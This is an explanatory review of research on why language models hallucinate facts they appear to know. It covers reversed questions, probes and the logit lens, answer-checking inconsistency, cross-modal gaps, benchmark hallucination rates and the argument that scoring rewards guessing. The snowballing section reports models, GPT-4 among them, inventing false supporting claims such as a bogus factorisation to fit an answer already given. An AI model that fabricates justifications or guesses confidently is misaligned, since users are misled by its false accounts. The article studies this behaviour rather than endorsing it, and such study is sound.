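# Why language models hallucinate when they already hold the information

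## Hallucination, stored knowledge and answering from evidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Researchers call it hallucination when this text reads well but is wrong. Often the model never learned the answer. In other cases, the model gives a false answer even though it learned the correct one in training or the user supplied a document or photograph that contained it.

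*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the textual form of this puzzle with the band Oasis. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Both questions concern the same fact, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the failure. The example doesn't describe a particular model, but the researchers also measured the problem on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could reproduce 95–98% of these facts when the prompt contained the passage leading up to them. But they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when answering questions, unless they could first write out intermediate reasoning (called thinking).

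Models that accept images can also answer wrongly about a picture they describe correctly. Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, asked eight models to compare the colours of a frisbee and a dress in a photograph, and seven answered wrongly. When asked about one object at a time, all eight described the frisbee as white and the dress as red, which is enough to answer the question. Across 670 questions of this type, the models' descriptions led to the right answer in 66.3% of the cases where the direct answer was wrong.

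Models can also give wrong answers about text in an image even when they can transcribe it correctly. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) had models transcribe text from an image and kept the questions whose answer appeared word for word in the transcript. On those questions Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 66.4% when it answered from its own transcript and 55.7% when it answered from the image. The gap was 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and absent for Gemini 4, so not every vision-language model has it.

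These results depend on the test used. A correct answer to a different question shows that the model can access the information when asked that question, but not whether the information played any part in the computation that produced the wrong answer.

### What counts as a hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. As an example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Errors of this kind conflict with facts about the world.

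In many uses of language models, known as grounded tasks, the answer must rest on supplied material, such as a contract, a chart or an X-ray. An answer can be true of the world and still depart from that material. In an example from *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. The user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) therefore separate factuality, or agreement with the facts of the world, from faithfulness, or agreement with the supplied material. In the wide sense, a hallucination is a plausible output that is false or that the supplied text or image does not support.

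Bang and colleagues prefer a narrower definition, in which a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its training data or its input, whether or not the output is true. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date but matches the data, so by their definition the model has not hallucinated. Their distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since this model needs newer information and teaching it to decline questions would not supply any. But outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, which makes the narrow definition hard to apply.

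### Where the information can be

An answer can draw on the model's weights, the prompt, or an image that comes with the prompt. The weights are the numbers in the network that training adjusts, and researchers call the information they hold parametric knowledge. The model acquires most of it during pretraining, when it processes a huge body of text and learns to predict each piece from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions or to say when it can't. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests and suitable replies, and developers often combine it with further training that rewards the replies people prefer.

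Researchers can't look up a fact in a model's weights as they would in a database, so they say that a model encodes a fact when it passes some stated test of storage. Calderon and colleagues, for instance, use a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the name in question. They have the model complete the statement, or answer a question placed after the passage, and count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable replies to either task are right. Recall, by contrast, means producing the stored fact in answer to a question.

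Information in the prompt is easier to verify because anyone can read it, but a model may still be unable to use it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word contains only one. Language models receive text in chunks that usually span several letters, so the spelling is less accessible to them than to a human reader.

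With images, human performance is the usual check. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, edited pictures of familiar things to make a count unusual, such as a rabbit with four ears. People who saw each picture for a few seconds gave the right count for 97.5% of the edited images, which shows that the evidence is easy to see. Sixteen models, mostly with thinking switched off, averaged 49.5% accuracy on the edited images and 91.6% on the originals.

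### From a question to the next token

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how models complete unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". Models use the same mechanisms to answer ordinary questions.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (The name of Pietro Mennea becomes four tokens: Piet, ro, Men and nea.) It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The version of GPT-2 in this study has 48 layers; GPT-J, the other model, has 28. Every layer computes an updated vector for every token, and that vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Two components do the updating. Attention brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens,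 and it is the only component that moves information from one position to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. The model adds both contributions to what was there before:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here xₗ is the hidden state after layer l, aₗ is the contribution of attention and mₗ that of the MLP.

To predict the next token, the model takes the final hidden state at the last position, here the position of "by", and multiplies it by a matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2 and GPT-J). This yields a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

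pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials turn a small difference between logits into a large ratio between probabilities. If the logit for "Apple" is 2 higher than the logit for "Microsoft", "Apple" is about seven times as probable. A system that uses greedy decoding outputs the most probable token, while one that uses sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which is why it can give different answers to the same question.

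The system adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. The commitment step is when the system emits the first token of the answer, because everything after that has to continue from it. Sometimes this token is only part of a word, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

### Recall in three stages

Geva and colleagues also asked how the weights produce "Apple", and their three-stage account is the origin of a now common way of thinking about recall. In the first stage, called enrichment, the MLPs in the early layers add a wide range of associations to the hidden state at the subject's last token, so the state for "Beats Music" holds far more than the name.

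To see what such a state contained, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the hidden state from a middle layer as if that layer were the last. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Cancelling the early MLP updates cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

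The relation ("is owned by") must also reach the last position, where the model forms its prediction. Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the last position to chosen words, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. It fell by 35–45% when they blocked attention to the words outside the subject and by up to 60% when they blocked attention to the subject. Blocking the other words had its largest effect in earlier layers, so the relation seems to arrive before the information about the subject does.

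In the last step, extraction, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to pull the matching attribute out of the enriched subject. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention update to the last position had the eventual answer as its top token. That token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was selecting it from many other associations.

The evidence is limited to two small, old models and to queries they answered correctly, so the account describes successful recall. Applying it to failure is an inference, though a natural one, since enrichment might leave out the needed attribute, the relation might arrive too weakly, or attention might extract a similar but wrong answer. The account also suggests why the direction of a question could matter. In the reversed Oasis question, the subject is the Boardwalk, and the model's many associations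 for "Oasis" are of little help if it has to start from the club.

### How a picture reaches the language model

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures. The image encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes vectors that describe them. A connector, often a small network, converts these vectors into visual tokens in the format the language model uses. The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question and produces an answer as described above.

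*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) explains that some developers of vision language models train a language model on text alone and attach the image encoder later (late fusion), while others mix text and images from the start of pretraining (early fusion). In both designs, the language model learns a great deal about how things usually look, such as that chickens have two legs.

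Information can go missing, or go unused, at each point along the way:

| Point in the system | What happens there | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The system may shrink the picture before processing it | Small print and thin lines become illegible |
| Image encoder | The encoder turns patches into vectors | The vectors keep what an object is and lose its exact position or number |
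| Connector | The connector converts the vectors for the language model | Nearby details merge |
| Language model's layers | Attention carries visual information to the last position | Attention passes over the relevant region, or a learned association outweighs it |
| Commitment step | The system emits the first token of the answer | The right token scores high and another scores higher |

Problems with the input are easy to demonstrate. Shi tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions it could answer from plain text, and enlarging the characters from 9 to 15 pixels raised the share of evidence it could transcribe from 49% to 86%. The encoder's role is more contested. According to the survey *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026), image encoders lose the fine spatial detail that charts require, so a model may copy the label "Revenue: $5M" correctly and still misjudge whether its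 bar is the tallest.

Vo and colleagues got a quite different result with pictures of animals that had an extra leg. A simple classifier could recover the leg count from the output of image encoders with 95.26% accuracy, but five commercial models answered questions about such pictures correctly only 2.12% of the time. Outsiders cannot inspect the commercial models' encoders, so the two figures describe different systems and the contrast is at most suggestive.

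### Reading information from hidden states

The classifier in that experiment was a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal vectors, usually its hidden states. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) use probes to study counting in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*. They gave four small open models images of one to nine objects and recorded the hidden state of the last text token at every layer. One of their probes has a weight vector for each possible count. It takes the dot product of each weight vector with the hidden state and outputs the count with the largest result. Training fits these weight vectors to the true counts without changing the model, and the researchers then score the probe on images not used in training.

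Three of the four probe designs scored above 80%, and their scores were close to perfect on Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers also trained a second set of probes to predict the model's own answer instead of the true count. The true count was readable in earlier layers, while the model's answer became most readable near the end. The researchers conclude that models often encode the correct count but output a wrong one. That conclusion is less secure for Qwen3-VL-8B because the Qwen models made fewer counting errors, so the high probe scores could come largely from images that the model also counted correctly.

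Information is decodable if a named method can recover it in this way. Researchers dispute how much a successful probe proves, because a model doesn't necessarily use everything a probe can find.

Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training, because it uses the model's own output matrix. However, it detects only information already in a form that matrix can translate into words, and Geva and colleagues caution that it is an approximation, especially in early layers. When Shi applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, the words printed in an image became decodable only from layer 24, although the image had begun to influence the answer at layer 14. Failing to find information with the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

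### The competing explanations

Kalai and colleagues use a statistical theory to argue that models hallucinate because training and tests reward guessing over abstention (declining to answer). Calderon and colleagues attribute hallucination mainly to recall, with the model failing to retrieve a fact stored in its weights when asked the question. A third explanation places the failure at the commitment step, where the correct token is a strong candidate but the model chooses another. Alzahrani and colleagues, like Vo and colleagues, point to priors, the answers a model favours from training before it weighs the evidence it is given. For pictures, researchers also disagree about whether the image encoder or the connector discards the necessary detail, or the language model receives that detail but doesn't use it.

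## How models contradict what they know

Each of these explanations has to account for a model that responds correctly to one request and then gives an incompatible response to another. This suggests that the model holds the knowledge and failed to use it the second time, but the correct response may instead have been a lucky guess or a phrase memorised from training. The two requests may also call for different skills, just as a person can recognise a tune without being able to sing it. Reversed questions, like the one about Oasis and the Boardwalk, produce one kind of contradiction, and researchers have measured at least four others.

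### Defining a concept and misapplying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it explained the scheme correctly. When they asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

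Their argument starts from exams. A short exam can test a person's grasp of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same manner. Mancoridis and colleagues describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant text as valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

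f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

A person can answer all the keystone questions correctly only if they understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but still departs from f* elsewhere. In that case, the exam doesn't measure the model's understanding as it would a person's.

The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples, write new ones under given constraints, and edit texts so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks, and misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The published failure rate for classification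 is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that pure guessing would score 1.

These failures could come from a wrong but stable idea of the concept. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether it was an example. GPT-4o's judgement conflicted with what it had set out to write in about 32% of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in about 31%. This incoherence was much rarer in DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, at about 2%.

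A model that defines a concept correctly may be unable to do anything else with it, because definitions of common concepts appear in countless texts and a model could simply reproduce one. When the researchers required several correct classifications as well as the definition, performance on further examples improved only modestly. Writing a poem also takes skills that defining a rhyme scheme doesn't, such as choosing words that will rhyme two lines later. GPT-4o's assessment of its own poem is better evidence that it still knew the rule, because it correctly applied the rule to the same text in which it had broken it.

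Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they report no human scores on the same tasks. The link to hallucination is an analogy, because a bad rhyme isn't a false statement about the world.

### Giving an answer and rejecting it

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7+8, but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured how often language models contradict themselves in this way. They called the request for an answer the generator query and the request to check it the validator query.

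A model that approves everything would look perfectly consistent, so on some tasks the model had to write a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one, then tell them apart. On other tasks it chose between two texts in random order. Random choices would score 50%. GPT-4 averaged 75.8%, ranging from 52.0% on a task with conflicting instructions to 95.3% on factual questions. Contradictions about facts were therefore already uncommon in 2023, at least on this kind of test. The score measures only agreement, so a model that gives a wrong name and later picks the same name counts as consistent.

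*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested whether newer models could check answers supplied to them, some right and some wrong, instead of their own. When asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 with low reasoning effort gave the right score 50% of the time. When checking supplied scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

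It is tempting to conclude that GPT 5.4 stores many scores that it can't produce. But a yes-or-no question is easy to get right by luck, and a final score is not. Suppose a model knew a share k of the scores and flipped a coin on the rest. Its average accuracy at checking, here 84%, would then be

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.84, which gives k = 0.68

On this simple assumption, the gap between checking and producing shrinks from 34 points to 18. Partial knowledge may explain some of the remaining gap, because remembering which team won can be enough to reject a false score. Checking also depends on how difficult the false answer is to reject. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

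Their training experiment is stronger evidence because they controlled what the models learned. They invented 150 facts, such as that the remedy Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to confirm the facts before they learned to state them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented ones fell sharply, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level. Since the facts were fictitious, earlier exposure can't explain the result.

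A model can still confirm a wrong answer when asked to check it. When the researchers changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions, the models stated the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this with the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American song chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random other song from the top ten. Checking seems to rely partly on familiarity, which doesn't always distinguish a true answer from one that used to be true.

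This suggests that producing answers and checking them are partly different skills. *RankAlign* (2025) points out that a generator has to select from an enormous number of possible answers, whereas a validator only has to say yes or no. In *UQ* (2025), a project that tests models on unsolved questions, the model that was better at answering was not always better at checking, and OpenAI's o3 checked answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. When a question has several good answers, a difference between what a model generates and what it validates need not be a contradiction. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) considers the case in which a model prefers one answer when generating but finds several acceptable when validating.

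However, models often make the same errors when checking answers as when producing them. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to medical image questions without being told which model had written each one. After adjusting for lenient checkers and for errors that fooled every model, the paper found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher if the answer was its own. A model's approval of its own answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, though its rejection is still informative.

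### Backing up a mistake with more mistakes

GPT-4 once claimed that 9677 is not a prime number because 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the model invented the factorisation to fit the answer it had already given.

The test used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime (it always was). The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college (none had). Each question in the third listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another (never possible). The prime and flight questions normally take more steps of working than a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, can do while computing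 a single token. Yet GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40% of the time. The models therefore usually committed to an answer before doing any of the working, and a coherent explanation then had to agree with that answer.

GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.87%. The researchers then took the false claims from each model's explanations and asked the same model about them in a new session. GPT-4 identified 87.03% of its false claims as false, and ChatGPT 67.37%.

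This is fairly direct evidence of retained knowledge, though only of the supporting claim, not the original question. GPT-4 could tell that 13 doesn't divide 9677 but probably couldn't tell in a single step that 9677 is prime. Two features of the design are reasons for caution. Every question in a set has the same correct answer, so a habit of saying "No" to questions about primes would produce very low accuracy. The same habit would raise the detection rate, because that rate covers only false claims, for which the right reply is "No".

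Models that reason before they answer are less prone to the original form of snowballing, in which the verdict comes before the working, but snowballing can still occur within their reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) follows gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it tries to date an award. The model starts with "maybe in 2005", makes up supporting details and ends up "fairly sure" of a wrong date. This is one example, and the survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) notes that longer reasoning creates more opportunities for both correction and error.

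*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured snowballing in longer answers by comparing the risk of an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim (U) with the risk after a supported one (S):

relative risk = P(next is U | current is U) / P(next is U | current is S)

The ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models got larger. A model with no information about a topic will make one unsupported claim after another without any snowballing, so a second analysis included only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. In those answers, the ratio ranged from 1.08 to 1.71. This control reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a model may have information about one part of a topic and not the next. A higher ratio also doesn't mean that larger models make more errors overall, since the risk after a supported claim may have fallen faster than the risk after an unsupported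 one.

Researchers also disagree about what causes snowballing, in which an early error leads to later ones. Zhang and colleagues think that models keep later statements consistent with earlier ones because training rewards text that fits its context. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to association, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the link to the wrong continuation, as a mention of "Lion King" strengthens the link to "Elton John". Researchers could test the two explanations by putting the wrong answer in the text without asserting it. If association is enough to cause snowballing, the later errors should still appear.

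The initial mistake can also come from the user. In *MM-Snowball* (2026), a test that uses conversations about pictures, one question presupposes something that isn't in the picture, and later questions call that thing "it" or "they". Models tended to stay consistent with the conversation rather than with the picture. This result is harder to interpret than Zhang and colleagues' because a tendency to agree with users could also produce it.

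### Answering differently when text becomes an image

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models the same questions as typed text, as an image of that text, and as a mixture of the two. The models also had to transcribe the image, and the main results include only questions for which every letter and digit in the transcript was right. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three formats 90.7% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 90.3% of the time. The lowest score, 6.6%, belonged to DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny.

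Low scores of this kind are weak evidence of contradiction. Three random guesses among four options agree 4 × (1/4)³ = 1/16 of the time, or about 6%, so on multiple-choice questions a model guessing at random would score about as well as DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny. More usefully, the researchers also took the questions each model solved in at least one format and calculated the share it failed in at least one other. This share was 8.7% for GPT-5-mini, 26.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 82.3% for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. Lucky guesses inflate this share too, though less for models that rarely guess.

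Familiarity is another possible cause, because the models' training data may have included typed versions of popular test questions. van Sprang and colleagues therefore generated new systems of equations that used only digits and the letters A to E, each with a whole-number solution. Qwen2.5-VL-32B read 99.3% of the images correctly, but it solved only 75.2% of the problems as images, compared with 87.2% as typed text. That difference is too large to be explained by luck or misreading. However, InternVL3-2B did better with images, solving 33.3% of the problems in that form and 14.0% as typed text.

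Qwen2.5-VL-32B evidently knew the algebra and could read the symbols, so its extra failures on images suggest that reading a problem and reasoning about it are separate skills. However, the transcript comes from a separate run, so it doesn't prove that the model had the same symbols available while solving the problem. When the researchers told models to transcribe each problem before solving it, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 10.1 points on the equations. Other models got worse on some tests, by as much as 13.1 points for DeepSeek-VL2-Small on general knowledge. Transcribing should have helped more consistently if access to the symbols were the whole problem.

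The inconsistency may be related to how models represent pictures and words internally. Among the open models, those that computed more similar vectors for a picture and the matching word also tended to answer more consistently, but this is a correlation across a handful of models. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) adds that comparing whole vectors doesn't separate the parts that carry the answer from the parts that don't.

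The gap seems to be closing in the leading models, since GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4 showed little or none in Shi's test. But both studies used printed text, which is close to what a language model handles best.

### How often current models hallucinate

Published hallucination rates vary widely, partly because they use different denominators. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a widely used test of closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its weights without searching. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in October 2026. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Two Google models have the lowest rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

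The site also publishes a net score, in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which lets us calculate rates over all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54. If c is the share it answered correctly, then c − 0.11(1 − c) = 0.54, so c is about 0.59. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of questions wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial answer or abstention | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
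|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also answers about one question in five wrong, compared with about one in twenty for Gemini 4 Carbon. (Values are approximate because the published scores are rounded.) Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% doesn't make it the most knowledgeable model either. It must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, because it isn't among the top three net scores. In an earlier edition of the ranking, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know, even if that is most of them.

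When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the lowest rate it highlighted was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The best models now abstain far more reliably, although the questions have changed and the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Newer models don't always abstain more than their predecessors. In the system card released with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower. How developers train and score models affects this trade-off.

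The error rate for long answers depends on whether claims or whole responses are counted. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reports that, on prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, 0.8% of the Thinking version's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The rate per response is higher because a response usually makes many claims.

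*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes two public rankings from the company Vectara that compare models on answers based on a supplied document. One of them, FaithJudge, uses a language model to measure the share of all responses that contain something the document doesn't support. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), this share ranges from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.85%. These models are one or more generations old, so the rates are a poor guide to late 2026, but they show that models widely used in 2025 made errors even with the source in the prompt.

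Figures for images mostly apply to particular kinds of question, and no single rate summarizes them. For instance, Alzahrani and colleagues found an error rate of about one half, which applies only to pictures edited to show an unusual count. In the test by van Sprang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's figure of 8.7% excludes every question the model failed in all three formats, so its error rate over all questions could be higher or lower.

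## Training and tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have unintentionally pushed models, in two ways, to guess when they can't answer a question instead of saying so. First, pretraining makes some false statements almost unavoidable in a base model, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Second, the tests that developers use to compare finished models give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI. They published a revised version of the argument in *Nature* in April 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

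### Writing a valid text and judging one

A base model could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting accurate training documents at random. But it would then predict new text badly, and pretraining rewards good prediction. Kalai and colleagues therefore asked how many errors to expect from a model that predicts text well.

They compared writing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. Half the examples in the judging test are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are texts picked at random from E. A language model can take this test without answering any questions, because it assigns a probability to every text. The researchers count a text as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. They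 then prove that

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text the model generates is false, and m is the share of the judging test that the model gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training text.

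The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of misjudged text. The first is false text that the model judges valid because it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|. Each such text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, but the model generates it at least twice as often as that. The second is valid text that the model judges invalid because its probability is too low. If such texts make up a share s of the training text, they make up s/2 of the test. A calibrated model gives about s of its total probability to texts below the threshold. The valid texts there get at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in total, so the rest must go to false texts.

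Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, the model could predict the training text better by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down by the same factor.

For example, suppose the training text never mentions one person's birthday and the model cannot abstain. One date is valid and 364 are false. With no basis for favouring any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid and gets half the test wrong. With m = 1/2 and δ = 0, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

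This judging test classifies each text by how likely the model would be to write it, rather than by asking the model whether the text is true. A model can therefore fail the test and still reject a false statement when asked about it directly. This makes GPT-4's rejection of its own invented factorisations compatible with the theorem.

### Facts that appear once

Some things, such as spelling, are easy to judge because they follow patterns, and base models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one at a time.

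If a birthday is missing from the training text, nothing in the model depends on the true date. The date could just as well have been chosen at random after training, so the model's judgements about it are no better than coin flips on average. The model therefore gets half of the judging test wrong for people whose birthdays are missing, and by the formula its error rate is at least about the share of birthday statements that concern them.

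A method of Alan Turing's uses the facts that appear exactly once to estimate how common the missing facts are. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining 999 didn't cover that person. The next new statement should therefore have about a 20% chance of concerning someone the collection doesn't cover. The paper's best-known claim builds on this estimate. It says that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

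The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E꜀| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. |E꜀| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With sr = 20% and 100 million examples, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18%, minus δ. With one million examples, the minimum drops to just under 8%, minus δ. So "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large collections.

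Facts seen once matter in the theorem because they indicate how many others never appeared in training. The theorem doesn't imply that models make errors on the facts they have seen once. The researchers also describe a calibrated model that remembers every fact it has seen, including those it saw once, and still has an error rate close to the lower bound. All its errors concern facts missing from its training data.

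Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. For a given type of question, a calibrated model abstains about as often as people did in its training text. But people mostly write about birthdays, for example, when they know them, so the model learns to answer birthday questions as often as those people do, even though it has the information less often.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derived an earlier bound for a setting without prompts or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large compared with the number of statements missing from it. Kalai and Vempala remove this dependence on size with an extra assumption about probabilities. They also assume that the missing statements are about equally likely to be true, or that their probabilities differ by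 a limited factor. This second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but less so for nationalities, which a surname can suggest.

### Why guessing survives later training

Hallucination still isn't inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It wouldn't hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated in their sense because its output wouldn't resemble ordinary text. Later training can move a language model toward this behavior, and it has already reduced some errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories.

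The researchers blame the remaining errors on how developers measure progress. Most tests award one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They reviewed ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may get a lower grade than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

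SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, shows how much the scoring matters. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible with few errors, and it counts abstentions separately. But developers often report only accuracy. In an article on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small models. The last three columns of the table below, calculated from their percentages, show the score per 100 questions with a penalty of 0, 1 or 3 points per error.

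| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it makes nearly three times as many errors. Subtracting more than about 0.04 points for each error reverses the ranking, because the penalty for its 49 extra errors then exceeds the credit for its two extra right answers.

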